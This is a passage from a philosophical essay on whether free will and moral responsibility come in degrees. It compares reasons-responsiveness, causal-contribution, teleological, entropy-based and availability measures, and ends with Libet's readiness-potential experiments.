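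Kaiserman (2020), in *Reasons-sensitivity and degrees of free will*, suggests a repair on behalf of Coates and Swenson. The measure becomes the distance to the nearest world in which the person has sufficient reason to do otherwise, divided by the distance to the nearest world in which she has such a reason and acts on it. The second distance can never be smaller than the first, so the ratio is 1 for someone who would act on the first sufficient reason to come up, and it falls towards 0 as she ignores more of them.

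The figures below are invented. Omar drinks his coffee out of strong habit. He would finish it even if a colleague next door urgently needed help, and only something like a fire would make him stop. Petra would put her cup down if her mother called from the next room, but for hardly any other reason. The last column shows how often each would stop across the same number of situations with sufficient reason to do so.

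| | Distance to nearest sufficient reason | Distance to nearest one acted on | Ratio | Situations in which the person responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 8 | 8 | 1 | 20 of 20 |
| Omar | 2 | 8 | 0.25 | 14 of 20 |
| Petra | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 of 20 |

Raw distance rates Ines and Omar as equally free, which is clearly wrong. The ratio separates them, but it gives Petra a perfect score because the one reason she cares about is the nearest. The share of situations in which a person responds puts Petra at the bottom, where she seems to belong, but someone must decide which situations to include and whether more likely ones should count for more. Omar's score of 14 out of 20 would fall if the list contained fewer fires and more colleagues in need.

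The ratio also fails for anyone who already had sufficient reason to do otherwise. Marcia and Thomas had both made a promise, so for each of them the nearest world with such a reason is the actual one. Its distance is zero, so the ratio is zero too, and everyone who knowingly does wrong would get the same score. One remedy is to count only worlds that contain some new reason. Another is to start from the person's decision, as Kaiserman does when he adapts the formula to a different theory. The ratio would then compare the nearest world in which Marcia decides to go with the nearest in which she decides to go and does. This would measure how reliably she carries out her decisions, but not how well she responds to reasons in making them.

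### How strongly would the person have had to want it?

Michael Moore, a philosopher of law, measures freedom by the strength of desire. He wants to avoid two extremes. One is to hold people responsible whenever they would have behaved differently in some circumstances, such as with a police officer beside them. The other is to excuse anyone who could not have acted differently given exactly the same causes, which would excuse everyone if determinism is true.

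On Moore's account, someone who does what she most wants is fully responsible, and her responsibility is in question only when she fails to. Suppose Alan most wants to keep to his diet but eats a slice of cake. He could have chosen otherwise, in Moore's sense, if he would have refused the cake had he wanted to badly enough. Alan had a lot of control if a slightly stronger wish to diet would have been enough, and none if he would have eaten the cake however much he wanted not to. Moore accepts that control therefore lies on a continuous scale, and that courts draw a somewhat arbitrary line across it when they separate people who can't do otherwise from people who merely won't.

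A second scale covers people who decide one thing and then do another. An addict might resolve to stop taking drugs, change her mind an hour later and give in. Moore asks how firmly she would have had to hold to her intention to act on it, and compares the answer with the firmness that morality requires of someone like her. Morality requires less firmness of a small child, or of a person whose drink someone has spiked. Kaiserman objects that whether the addict acted freely should not depend on whether the act was wrong. If taking drugs is morally permissible, as Moore is somewhat inclined to think, then morality doesn't require her to stick to her resolution at all.

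### The poisoned cake and the unused device

Kaiserman also gives an example against measuring freedom by how close the real world is to one in which the person acts differently. Becky has poisoned Alan's cake without his knowledge. She regrets it and comes very close to telling him. If she had told him, he wouldn't have eaten the cake, so her near-confession brings a world in which he doesn't eat it much closer to the real one. But Alan's self-control is the same whether or not she nearly told him.

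Moore's strength-of-desire measure passes this test, since Becky doesn't affect how much Alan would have had to want to diet, but the ratio fails it. Suppose a warning from his doctor, at distance 2, would not have stopped Alan, and only something at distance 8 would have. His score is 0.25. If we add Becky's confession at distance 1, to which he would respond, his score jumps to 1. The share of situations in which he responds would change much less, because the confession is only one situation among many.

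Frankfurt cases cause more trouble for Moore's measure because they make a person's score depend on a neuroscientist who never intervenes. In one case, Alan eats the cake with as much control as anyone could want, but a neuroscientist would have made him choose it if she had detected a strong desire not to. He would have eaten the cake however strongly he had wanted to refuse, so on Moore's measure he had no control. In another case, Alan eats because of a severe compulsion, but the neuroscientist would have cured him the moment he strongly wanted to stop, so he gets a high score.

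Coates and Swenson anticipated this objection. They imagine two murderers whose decisions come about in the same way, one of whom has a neuroscientist standing by. To keep the murderers equally blameworthy, they say that only similarity between the causes leading up to the act matters, so facts with no causal influence on the act don't count. They could give the same reply about Becky, since her hesitation had no influence on Alan. But that reply would create a problem for the case of the two robbers, because the claim that Alexandra and Davis could easily have known about the cameras depends partly on how visibly the shopkeepers displayed them. If the shopkeepers' display counts, it is hard to see why Becky's near-confession doesn't.

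Another reply is to ask what Alan would have done if the relevant features of his own brain had stayed as they were. That deals with the neuroscientist, who would have changed them. Kaiserman answers with a case where the back-up is already inside Alan. Alan eats the cake for ordinary reasons, but he has a dormant compulsion that would have taken over if he had strongly wanted to refuse. He still seems fully responsible, because the compulsion did nothing. Kaiserman thinks a similar case can be built for any sense of "could have done otherwise", starting from any person who supposedly isn't responsible because he lacks that ability. Whatever took the ability away stays in place as an unused back-up, and the person acts from the same causes as someone who plainly is responsible. He will now seem responsible, though he still couldn't have done otherwise in that sense. In a related argument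 in *Alternative possibilities in context*, Kaiserman considers the reply that "could have acted otherwise" changes its meaning with context, so that people in Frankfurt cases have the kind of alternative that counts, and concludes that this reply fails too.

Fischer and Ravizza can handle the dormant compulsion because they hold fixed the mechanism that actually operated, which was not the compulsion. But their account then depends on how we describe mechanisms. Coates and Swenson describe Marcia's as "depressed practical reasoning". If we called it simply practical reasoning, we could hold it fixed while imagining her free of depression, and she would look as reactive as Thomas. The more a theory relies on the process that actually produced the act, the less clear it is why imagined alternatives should matter at all.

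### What actually moved the person

Carolina Sartorio explains freedom without appealing to alternatives. Kaiserman and Kodsi (2018), in *Review of Carolina Sartorio's Causation and Free Will*, illustrate her view with another Frankfurt case, in which Frank shoots Furt for his own reasons while a neuroscientist stands by. The neuroscientist does nothing to cause the shooting, so Sartorio concludes that Frank is as free as he would be if the neuroscientist weren't there. On her view, two actions can't differ in freedom unless they differ in what caused them.

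This seems to leave out responsiveness, since people can do the same thing for the same reason and differ in control. A coffee addict and an ordinary coffee drinker may both drink because they like the taste. Sartorio answers that absences can be causes, as when a gardener's failure to water a plant causes its death. The ordinary drinker drinks partly because nobody has offered her £100 not to and because there is no dirt in the cup. These absences don't help cause the addict to drink, because she would have drunk the coffee even with the offer or the dirt. On this account, a person is sensitive to reasons when the causes of her action include the absence of a wide enough range of sufficient reasons against it.

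The word "sufficient" matters. Suppose someone offers Anne a billion pounds to eat an apple. An offer of £100 not to eat it would make no difference to her, but she is perfectly free. Sartorio can say that £100 would not have been a sufficient reason in that situation.

Kaiserman and Kodsi think this only moves the problem. They imagine Barry, who likes coffee but isn't addicted. He would finish his cup while a friend needed rescuing because he is a bad friend, and he would turn down £100 because he enjoys the attention. Dirt wouldn't put him off because he is unhygienic. Barry ignores as many good reasons as an addict does, but he seems free. They also describe an army captain who abandons her mission to rescue a stranded soldier, and who believes so firmly in leaving nobody behind that she would have gone even if the risks had made it wrong. Someone with a compulsion to answer distress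 signals might behave identically in every situation, but the captain's decision expresses her character and the other person's does not. Kaiserman and Kodsi suspect that Sartorio needs something like Fischer and Ravizza's mechanisms after all.

They also question whether causation matches freedom as closely as Sartorio needs. Suppose a witness to a robbery is too frightened and lazy to call the police, and the phone lines are down without her knowing. Her failure to call isn't free, and Sartorio explains this by saying that fear caused her not to try but did not cause her not to call. Yet Sartorio says that Frank's reasons did cause him to shoot Furt, even though he would have shot Furt whatever his reasons. To separate the cases, she proposes that a cause makes a difference, meaning that its absence would not have caused the same effect. But if the witness had been brave, the broken line,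 not her bravery, would have caused her failure to call. So fear can count as a cause by Sartorio's own test, and she loses her explanation of why the witness isn't free.

### Measuring freedom by what reasons contributed

Kaiserman nevertheless thinks Sartorio is right to look at causes, and his contribution account turns her idea into a graded measure in three steps.

Kaiserman begins with causation. Nothing can be 40% caused, but one factor can contribute more than another to causing something. Similarly, a person either is or isn't an author of a book, but one of two authors may have written most of it. Kaiserman thinks of the causes of an event as a group that was together sufficient for it, but would not have been if any member had been missing. He thinks some members may do more than others to make the group sufficient.

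Kaiserman then claims that the causes that make an action free are reasons for it and, following Sartorio, the absence of reasons against it. Other philosophers might instead choose causes that express a person's deepest values, or how much she cares about other people.

Finally, he equates the degree of responsibility with how much these causes contributed. A person is fully responsible if they did everything and not responsible at all if they did nothing. Unused devices and dormant compulsions don't count, because they contributed nothing.

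Drug addicts fall at different points on this scale. Some take a drug because it will relieve withdrawal and they see no strong enough reason against it. They are fully responsible, even if their choice is unwise, because someone can act wholly from reasons and still ignore better ones. In others, a cue such as the sight of a syringe may trigger drug use without involving their reasons at all. Most addicts are somewhere in between. Kaiserman draws on work by Richard Holton and Kent Berridge, who stress that addicts often want a drug intensely while knowing that it will bring them no pleasure. Such a craving moves people to act without giving them a reason to. Moore, by contrast, would hold an addict fully responsible if she noticed that her craving conflicted with her other desires and settled the conflict in favour of the craving.

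The account applies to good behaviour as well. A child resists eating one marshmallow because she will get two later, which is what she most wants. Moore would give her full credit. But suppose she would have given in at another time of day, with more distractions, or with a marshmallow of a different colour. On Kaiserman's account, reasons then caused her restraint only with the help of lucky circumstances, so she deserves only part of the credit.

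This example also shows where the account is vulnerable. Every action depends on many conditions that aren't reasons, such as the presence of oxygen. If they all counted as contributing causes, nobody would ever be fully responsible. Kaiserman has to treat oxygen as a background condition and the marshmallow's colour as a cause, and he acknowledges that how to distinguish the two is a crucial question.

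Barry is still a difficult case too. Kaiserman's preferred version includes only reasons that fit the person's own values and evidence. Barry doesn't care about his friends, so a friend's emergency may not be a reason for him, and he can count as fully free. But an addict who sincerely values nothing above her drug might count as fully free for the same reason.

### Can contributions be given numbers?

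Sartorio thinks that degrees of causal contribution are an illusion. *Causation comes in degrees* (Demirtas, 2022) sets out her argument, which compares two shootings. In the first, a bird slows your bullet so much that it could not kill the victim alone, but the bird also dislodges a boulder, and the bullet and boulder together are fatal. In the second, you and many others shoot the victim at the same moment, and any one of the bullets would have been enough. Your shot was necessary but not sufficient for the death in the first case, and sufficient but not necessary in the second. Sartorio finds no answer to the question of which shot contributed more, because that depends on whether we use necessity or sufficiency as the standard.

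Demirtas replies that a clash between two standards doesn't show that there is nothing to measure. Utilitarians and Kantians disagree about which acts are right, but few people conclude that rightness is an illusion. He also gives an example of an easy comparison. If a tank needs ten gallons and Suzy pours in seven and Timmy three, both contributions are necessary and neither is sufficient, but Suzy plainly contributes more. Historians, doctors and courts make comparisons like this all the time.

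Demirtas makes a good case that some contributions are larger than others. Kaiserman also needs a way to measure the contributions of cravings and reasons, which have no common unit. Kaiserman has explored measuring a contribution by how much it raises the probability of the effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that an addict has no chance of taking a drug without either a craving or a reason, a 10% chance with only the reason, a 20% chance with only the craving, and a 90% chance with both. If we count the reason first, it adds 10 points and the craving adds 80. If we count the craving first, it adds 20 points and the reason adds 70. The reason's share of the total is therefore either 11% or 78%, and no fact about the addict determines which order is correct. We could average the two shares, but that would be a convention. Dividing an effect between two causes makes less sense the more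 they depend on each other.

So the contribution account can rank cases where one kind of cause clearly dominates, such as a patient who writes compulsively because of a brain tumour and a novelist who writes because she has a story to tell, but it can't give most addicts a percentage.

### Difficulty and the quality of reasons

Nelkin (2016), in *Difficulty and Degrees of Moral Praiseworthiness and Blameworthiness*, raises a separate objection to Coates and Swenson's account of "harder" as "further away". She argues that praise and blame depend partly on how difficult an act is and how much a person must sacrifice to do it. She thinks that even fine-grained measures of reasons-responsiveness, including Coates and Swenson's, fail to capture difficulty.

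The distance to the nearest world in which someone acts may not match how hard it is for them to act. If Thomas were so selfish that only a million dollars would have got him off the couch, the nearest world in which he goes would be as remote as Marcia's, but going would still have taken him almost no effort. By the distance measure, his extra selfishness would make him less responsible. Another woman might be as depressed as Marcia but so determined that she nearly always drags herself out. The world in which she does so is close, even though it takes all the effort she can manage.

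If difficulty is a separate factor, we need an account of what it is. Gwen Bradford identifies it with the amount of intense effort an activity takes. In *On Being Difficult*, von Kriegstein (2019) agrees that this captures something important about how difficulty relates to achievement, but rejects it as an account of difficulty.

Other philosophers doubt that difficulty matters for its own sake. Suppose a man misses a friend's piano recital because of a heavy snowstorm. His friend will probably blame him less than if he had missed it on a fine day. One explanation is that staying at home in a storm is weaker evidence that he doesn't care. On this view, difficulty reduces blame only when it weakens the evidence that someone cared too little, which would explain why we don't excuse a spiteful person for finding it hard to be kind. A more radical view is that difficulty doesn't affect what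 anyone deserves. We might still praise someone warmly for doing what he finds hard, but to encourage him, not because he deserves more praise than someone who finds it easy.

Hannah Tierney accepts that difficulty matters but argues that the quality of a person's reasons also affects how responsible she is. Suppose two people find it equally hard to tell the truth at an inquest. One lies to protect a frightened friend and the other to hurt an enemy. Most people would blame the second more. Kaiserman's treatment of addicts suggests a reply. He thinks an addict who takes a drug to avoid the pain of withdrawal is less blameworthy than one who takes it for fun because the first has a better justification, though both may be equally responsible. If he is right, Tierney has identified a difference in how wrong the lies are, and the liars may have been equally free.

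### How much sense does the behaviour make?

Sehon (2008), in *Teleology and Degrees of Freedom*, thinks that to explain an action by a reason is to state the action's goal. Most of the theories so far instead treat reasons as causes or consider their hypothetical effects. For Sehon, when we say that Josephine goes upstairs in order to get her shoes, we aren't claiming that something in her mind made her legs move. We find such explanations by looking for the account on which the person is most rational. Going upstairs has to be a sensible way to get the shoes, and having them has to be worth something to her.

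Sehon proposes that behaviour is free to the extent that we can make rational sense of the person at the time. A person's goals explain some behaviour very well and some hardly at all. A blush, for example, serves no goal and would have happened whatever the person wanted. On this view, determinism is irrelevant to how free an action is, because asking what caused the action is different from asking what it was for.

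The proposal gives a plausible ranking of addicts. Someone who takes heroin against her own judgement is only minimally free. She is pursuing a goal, the relief of an urge, but resisting would serve her far better, and she would take the drug despite almost any reason not to. A user who wholeheartedly approves of her habit is freer, because her behaviour at least fits her values. But she is less free than a contented coffee drinker, who would cut back if coffee turned out to be ruining her health. Harry Frankfurt's early theory would put the willing heroin user and the coffee drinker in the same category.

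Sehon also polled the students in one of his classes about two cases, using a five-point scale from completely free to completely unfree. In one, a smoker lights up against her own judgement and feels that she can't help it. In the other, someone eats twenty biscuits because a genetic mutation makes her ravenous. For each case, 13 of the 18 students chose one of the three middle options. A poll of so few students, all from a philosophy class, is a weak guide to what people in general think, and some may have chosen the middle because they were unsure.

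A natural objection to treating freedom as a matter of rationality is that it makes bad or foolish choices automatically less free, which gives wrongdoers an excuse. Sehon considers Jake, a factory owner who saves money by polluting a river, although he knows it is wrong and will ruin poor fishing families downstream. If doing right would have been more rational, Jake seems less than fully free. Sehon answers that Jake's choice makes sense because it fits his selfish values perfectly. He adds that nobody is perfectly rational and that freedom shouldn't require it. This answer lets us call Jake free, but it also implies that a second owner who pollutes the river while hating himself for it would be less free than Jake, because his behaviour conflicts with his values. Sehon therefore seems committed to the odd conclusion that the second owner's guilty conscience makes him less responsible.

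Sehon allows that a choice can be rational without cool calculation. Huckleberry Finn tears up the letter that would have returned the runaway slave Jim to his owner, though he believes he will go to hell for it. He acts against his own considered judgement, but through his feelings for Jim he has recognised a value that his upbringing denied. Sehon thinks this choice is at least as free as betraying Jim would have been.

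Cases like Huck's make Sehon doubt that there is a single scale. A person's beliefs may be consistent but false, and her actions may serve her short-term interests, her friends or morality without serving all three. He thinks some people are clearly easier to make sense of than others, but that no formula combines all these factors. If he is right, his theory couldn't give precise scores like those in the coffee example either.

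The clearest cases of free action on Sehon's scale can involve people who feel they have no alternative. When the authorities ordered Martin Luther to recant in 1521, he is supposed to have said that he could do no other. His refusal followed from his deepest convictions, so by this measure it was about as free as an action can be, even if everyone who knew him could have predicted it.

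## Is a choice freer when it is less predictable or has more open options?

Libertarians have a reason to consider Luther's refusal to recant less free than Sehon does. They think freedom requires an open choice, and Luther had none if he really could do no other. Openness also seems to come in degrees, since the chance that a person will take an option can be high, low or almost nil. So a libertarian could hold that the more open a choice is, the freer it is.

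### Torn decisions

Balaguer (2023), in *Libertarianism*, develops this idea for what he calls torn decisions. In a torn decision, a person has reasons for several options, feels torn about which is best, and decides while still torn. Ralph, for example, is torn between chocolate and apple pie and eventually orders the chocolate. Someone with a good job offer in a city she dislikes may also have to decide while torn. Taking one of ten identical cans of soup is not a torn decision, because nobody feels torn about it.

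Balaguer places torn decisions on a continuum. At one end, Ralph's choice of pie is wholly undetermined. His conscious reasons are evenly balanced, the real chances of his ordering each pie are roughly even, and nothing else affects which one he orders. At the other end, something outside his conscious reasons, such as an unconscious compulsion or an earlier event in his brain, makes him order the chocolate pie. In between, such a factor might only make him 70% or 80% likely to order it. Balaguer thinks that such a choice is partly free.

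A "wholly undetermined" choice can still have causes. Ralph's reasons cause his choice in the sense that they make it likely he will order one of the two pies, and they may even rule out everything else on the menu. They leave open only which pie he will order. If Nora was similarly torn when she marked her ballot, the order of the names was an outside factor of the kind Balaguer has in mind. Since she would have voted for Doyle if Doyle had been listed first, her vote belongs at or near the determined end.

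Timothy O'Connor, a libertarian who thinks that people themselves cause their free choices, argues in *Degrees of Freedom* (2009) that freedom requires a basic capacity to choose. A person either has or lacks this capacity, but people who have it can be more or less free. In another work from that year, quoted in Durham's *A Formal Model for Adaptive Free Choice in Complex Systems* (2020), he writes that this freedom "comes in degrees and can vary over time within an individual". His conditions for free will include being aware of reasons and being able to examine one's own desires. Someone may do both better on a calm morning than after a sleepless night, even if the odds of each choice are the same.

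### Measuring openness in bits

Georgiev (2021), in *Quantum propensities in the brain cortex and free will*, proposes a formula for the amount of free will in a choice:

F = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each option, and the formula adds up the results for all the options. The total, called entropy, is the average amount of information an observer would gain by finding out what the person chose, with each option weighted by its probability. Learning that someone took an option with a 50% chance gives 1 bit of information, a 25% option gives 2 bits, and a certain one gives none.

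Georgiev applies the formula to a choice between vanilla and chocolate ice cream. The 99/1 case below is an addition.

- **50/50:** (0.5 × 1) + (0.5 × 1) = 1 bit. Georgiev calls this choice completely free.
- **75/25:** (0.75 × 0.415) + (0.25 × 2) = about 0.81 bits, so the choice is partly free.
- **99/1:** (0.99 × 0.0145) + (0.01 × 6.64) = about 0.08 bits.
- **100/0:** 0 bits, so the choice is not free at all.

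An equally open choice between a cone and a cup would add another bit, whether the person chose the flavour and the container separately or together.

The probabilities have to be real features of the world, not a measure of the observer's ignorance. A deterministic system can be so sensitive to tiny differences that nobody could forecast its behavior, but Georgiev still gives it a score of zero. So even on this account, being hard to predict isn't enough for freedom.

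The formula has some strange results. If Hannah is resolutely honest and has a 99% chance of telling the truth when a lie would help her, she scores 0.08 bits. A man who decides by tossing a coin scores 1 bit, which makes him about twelve times as free. A shopper who is equally likely to take any of ten identical cans scores about 3.3 bits, more than someone torn between two careers. Georgiev (2023), in *Causal potency of consciousness in the physical world*, adds that learning creates biases and so changes how much free will a person has. By this measure, a patient who learns which of two doctors is competent becomes less free in choosing between them.

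Georgiev also applies the formula to the brain as a whole. When an electrical signal reaches a connection between two cells in the cortex, the connection releases its chemical messenger with a probability of about 0.35. That amounts to 0.93 bits per signal, and Georgiev calculates that the whole cortex has more than 96 terabytes of free will per second. But nobody chooses whether a particular connection releases its messenger, so this total mostly counts random events that are not choices.

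Libertarians don't have to accept these results. Robert Kane thinks that a choice can be free even if a person's character determines it, as long as she formed that character through earlier undetermined choices. Hartman (2020), in *Indirectly Free Actions, Libertarianism, and Resultant Moral Luck*, suggests that Luther's refusal could have inherited its freedom in this way. Hannah's honesty may have a similar history. This is a reasonable defence of both, but it means that we can't tell how free a choice is from its odds at the moment of choice.

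Durham agrees with the philosopher Robert Nozick that an undetermined act might just be random, and places choices between equally weighted options at the random end of a spectrum, not the freest end. In Durham's formula, a choice is freer if the options are distinct, the person has time to weigh them, and choosing an option reliably leads to getting it. Choosing between a carrot and a pepper is therefore freer than choosing between two nearly identical carrots, which resolves the soup can problem. But Durham then multiplies the scores of separate choices to get a person's total free will. A choice between nearly identical carrots scores close to zero, so it could bring the total close to zero even if the person's other choices were much freer.

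### The Saint and the Conscientious Criminal

Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, reject the link between freedom and unpredictability. They see free will as the power to follow one's understanding when one's inclinations conflict with it. They give this power a value, α, between 0 and 1. If a person's understanding favors a good act and her inclinations favor a bad one, α is the probability that she does the good act.

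Nayakar and Srikanth's "Saint" has an α of 1 and always does the good act. Her entropy is zero, but she has the most free will possible. The "Conscientious Criminal" knows he ought to behave well but can't always resist his criminal tendencies. His α is 0.5, so he behaves well about half the time. Georgiev's formula gives him the top score for a choice between two options, while Nayakar and Srikanth say he has low free will. Someone with an α of 0 always gives in, and he has no freedom even though he is as predictable as the Saint.

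This is a much better account of Hannah, but it has two problems. If a person's understanding and inclination favour the same act, she will do it whatever her α is, so we can't tell from her behaviour how free she was. The model also gives the wrong result for Huckleberry Finn, who believed that he ought to return Jim to slavery but was too fond of him to do it. Because Huck followed his inclination against his understanding, the model would count him as unfree in one of the best choices he ever made.

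Nayakar and Srikanth also claim that no algorithm can compute α in general, and that free will must therefore lie partly outside physics. They argue that a person who hears a prediction about herself can always do the opposite. But a simple program could also read a prediction and do the opposite, and we wouldn't call it free. The idea that freedom is the power to act on one's understanding doesn't depend on this argument.

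### The luck objection

Any theory that ties freedom to openness has to explain why an open choice isn't just luck. Peter van Inwagen and others illustrate the problem by imagining that God rewinds the universe to the moment before a choice and lets it run again. If God did this a hundred times as Ralph was ordering pie, Ralph would order chocolate in about fifty of the replays and apple in the rest. His character, reasons and thoughts up to that moment would be the same in every replay, so nothing about him explains why he orders chocolate in some and apple in others.

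In *Determinism and Its Relevance to the Free-Will Question*, Balaguer replies that if Ralph is the one deciding, we should expect his choice to vary across replays. He is torn, so if he ordered chocolate every time, we would suspect that something other than his conscious reasons was pushing him. In every replay, Ralph chooses, and nothing makes him choose as he does. Balaguer adds that the odds are even because Ralph's own reasons are evenly balanced.

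This is a good argument that the choice belongs to Ralph, but it is less clear that he controls which pie he orders. Pereboom objects that on theories like Balaguer's the agent disappears when the choice is made, because everything that led up to it leaves both options open and the person does nothing further to settle it. Balaguer answers that the conscious choice itself settles it. He accepts that there may be a stronger kind of control, in which the person causes one option to win, and claims only that the weaker kind is worth having. The weaker kind may be enough for choosing a pie, but suppose a witness is torn about whether to betray a friend, and does so. If the moment were replayed many times with exactly the same thoughts leading up to it, the witness would stay loyal in half of the replays, so it's hard to see how the witness could deserve blame in Pereboom's basic sense.

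When the odds of a choice are closer to 0 or 1, luck matters less, but so does openness. Balaguer imagines people whose desires make every choice at least 99.99999% likely. Their choices are not determined, but he denies that they have libertarian freedom, because the tiny chance of choosing otherwise adds nothing to their control. Some luck also remains. Hannah would lie in about one replay in a hundred, and that lie would be harder to explain than either of Ralph's orders, because her reasons were so strongly against it.

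Van Inwagen thinks that people have free will, but he considers it a mystery because he sees no way to solve the problem of luck. *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* defends his challenge to libertarians who hope to solve the problem. McKenna (2025) argues that compatibilists face it too and that reasons-responsiveness isn't enough to solve it.

### Are fixed odds a constraint?

Some philosophers think that fixed odds take away freedom whether they are high, low or even. In *Does Quantum Mechanics allow for Free Will?*, Goff supposes that the laws of physics give him a 90% chance of watering his dragon tree. If someone made a million exact duplicates of him, about 900,000 would water the plant, and repeating the experiment would give roughly the same figure each time. Goff argues that this regularity would not exist if the choice were really up to each duplicate. In his view, a law that sets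 the odds at 90% constrains a person as much as one that sets them at 100%.

But stable totals don't by themselves show that anyone is constrained. If Goff is 90% likely to water the plant because he is fond of it, the duplicates are mostly doing what they want. The objection works best against libertarians who think a free choice must be independent of everything that came before it, including the person's own desires. Thyssen and Wenmackers (2020), in *Degrees of freedom*, also see a tension between freedom and "statistical determinism". They point out that indeterminism comes in degrees, and they classify scientific theories by how much freedom they allow.

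Drawing on work with the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, Potter (2025) replies to several versions of the luck objection in *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency*. They argue that the future is unsettled all the time. The state of a brain and the laws of physics only limit what can happen next, and the way a living thing is organised limits it further, much as software limits where electrons flow in a computer without breaking any physical law. Natural selection favoured animals that could control their behaviour amid this noise. They think that many critics instead picture the brain as a deterministic machine that an occasional random event knocks off course, in which case any undetermined choice would result from a random event.

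Potter and Mitchell reject the assumption that each option has a fixed probability before the person decides, citing how thinking unfolds in real time. They concede that nobody controls every small event in their own brain, but they think people usually have enough control to get what they want at the level of detail they care about.

Potter and Mitchell explain convincingly how a creature made of noisy parts can control what it does. But *The Disutility of Indeterminism* (2025), a reply to them, points out that on their own view control emerges only when something constrains the indeterminism. An animal with the same organisation in a deterministic world would seem to have just as much control. The appeal to thinking as a process may not help either. An earlier attempt to avoid the luck objection treated a decision as an extended process instead of an event, and *Bad luck once again* objects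 that the person's reasons still don't explain why the process ended in one choice and not another. To show that openness makes people freer, libertarians need to show that it adds to people's control, and Potter and Mitchell's reply shows only that openness needn't destroy control.

### Options that are available to a degree

An option can also be open to someone in the sense that she can take it, however unlikely she is to do so. Economists and political philosophers measure freedom of choice by comparing people's sets of options. According to *Nicolas Côté on measuring freedom* (2020), a summary of Côté's work, existing measures classify options only as perfectly accessible or perfectly inaccessible. In *Weakness of will and the measurement of freedom* (2020), Côté argues that availability is a matter of degree. A lack of willpower can make an option much harder to pursue without ruling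 it out.

Côté's view is a natural way to describe the smoker in Sehon's poll, who smokes against her own judgement. On this view, not smoking can be available to her, but only to a limited degree.

The table uses invented figures to compare this idea with entropy. Adding up the degrees of availability is only the simplest way to adapt a measure that counts options.

| | Chance of each option | Entropy | Availability of each option | Total |
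|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hannah tells the truth or lies | 99%, 1% | 0.08 bits | 1, 1 | 2 |
| The coin-tosser tells the truth or lies | 50%, 50% | 1 bit | 1, 1 | 2 |
| An addict takes a drug or abstains | 99%, 1% | 0.08 bits | 1, 0.2 | 1.2 |

Entropy gives Hannah and the addict the same score because their choices are equally predictable. But Hannah could easily lie and doesn't want to, while the addict would find it very hard to abstain even if he wanted to. Measuring availability captures this difference, and it doesn't rate the coin-tosser as freer for being undecided.

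How we define availability matters a great deal. If it meant the chance that a person will take an option, lying would be almost unavailable to Hannah, and we would face Georgiev's problem again. If it meant the chance that a person would succeed after choosing an option, going outdoors would be fully available to the agoraphobic man who can't bring himself to choose it. We need a definition between these two that takes account of how hard it is to make a choice and stick to it, which brings back the difficulties of measuring control by a person's response to reasons.

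Other people can also affect how secure an option is. One measure proposed in Côté's thesis, *Measuring Freedom, and its Value* (2021), depends on how much the world would have to change for a person to lose an option. By this measure, a worker whose boss could, on a whim, stop her from joining a union has less freedom than one whose boss could not, even if neither boss interferes. Like Coates and Swenson's measure of responsibility, this measure requires a way to judge the distance between possible worlds.

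Côté measures the freedom that people's opportunities give them, not how much praise or blame they deserve for using it. Both names on Nora's ballot were fully available to her, and would have been in any order. She would therefore get the highest score on a measure of availability, even though the order of the names decided her vote.

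## Does brain activity before a conscious decision show that the choice was not free?

An option isn't really available to someone if her brain has settled on another before she thinks she is choosing. Some neuroscientists believe this happens all the time. They have found brain activity that comes before both a movement and the moment when people say they decided to move. These experiments don't involve hidden stimuli. If the neuroscientists are right, the participants are instead unaware of the early part of their own decision.

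### Libet's clock

In 1965, Kornhuber and Deecke reported that the brain's electrical activity, measured at the scalp, begins to change slowly before a voluntary movement, sometimes a second or more before it. They called this change the readiness potential. The neuroscientist Benjamin Libet wanted to know whether the conscious intention to move comes before or after the readiness potential begins.

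In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) collected data from five students. The students watched a spot of light circle a screen like a clock hand, once every 2.56 seconds. After the first full turn, they flexed the fingers or wrist of their right hand whenever they felt like it. The researchers asked them not to plan the movement and to let the urge appear by itself. After each movement, the students reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the forearm recorded when the muscle became active, and electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential. This signal is too faint to measure reliably in a single trial, so the researchers averaged 40 movements at a time.

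When students reported no planning, the average order of events was as follows:

- **550 milliseconds before the muscle became active:** the readiness potential began.
- **200 milliseconds before:** the student became aware of wanting to move.
- **0:** the muscle became active.

The brain activity therefore began about 350 milliseconds before the reported urge. To check the reports, Libet and colleagues gave the students weak pulses on the hand at random times. On average, the students reported these as about 50 milliseconds earlier than they occurred. Correcting for that error moves the urge to 150 milliseconds before the movement and widens the gap to 400 milliseconds. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain starts a spontaneous movement, or at least starts preparing it, before the person is aware of any decision.

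The pulse test shows that people can time a sensation fairly well, but nobody can check when an urge began. *Free Will and Neuroscience* (Lavazza, 2016) describes an experiment by Banks and Isham in which people heard a tone 5 to 60 milliseconds after they pressed a button. The longer the delay, the later they said they had intended to press. People seem to work out partly in hindsight when they formed an intention. Delays this short probably couldn't explain a gap of 350 milliseconds, but the result makes it doubtful that people can report the exact moment.

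Haggard and Eimer, whose study Lavazza also describes, compared trials in which people reported an early intention with trials in which they reported a late one. If the readiness potential caused people's awareness of their intention, it should have started earlier when the awareness came earlier, but it tended to start later. A different signal, which appears when the brain prepares a particular hand to move, did start earlier.

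### The veto

Libet (1999), in *Do We Have Free Will?*, argued that people cannot consciously start a spontaneous act but can consciously stop it. He did not conclude that free will is an illusion. The urge becomes conscious about 150 milliseconds before the muscle is active, and he estimated that the act can no longer be stopped in the last 50 milliseconds, which leaves about 100 milliseconds to veto it.

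Some of Libet's participants reported feeling an urge and suppressing it. The equipment could not record their brain activity in these cases, because a muscle signal had to trigger the recording. Libet therefore asked people to plan a movement for a set time and then cancel it 100 to 200 milliseconds beforehand. A large readiness potential still appeared, so a readiness potential does not guarantee a movement. But cancelling a planned movement is different from resisting a sudden urge.

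The veto may also begin unconsciously, and if an unconscious start makes an act unfree, it should make a veto unfree too. Libet replied that a veto might not need any earlier unconscious process, because controlling an urge is different from becoming aware of one. His main support was that no experiment had ruled this out, but Lavazza cites later work in which brain activity also preceded the decision to hold back.

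Libet accepted that implication. He argued that nobody holds people responsible for acts they cannot consciously control, such as movements during an epileptic seizure. But someone having a seizure also can't respond to reasons, which may better explain why we excuse them. A person who holds back an insult because it would hurt a friend is responding to a reason, even if the process that stops her begins before she notices it.

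### Predicting a choice from brain activity

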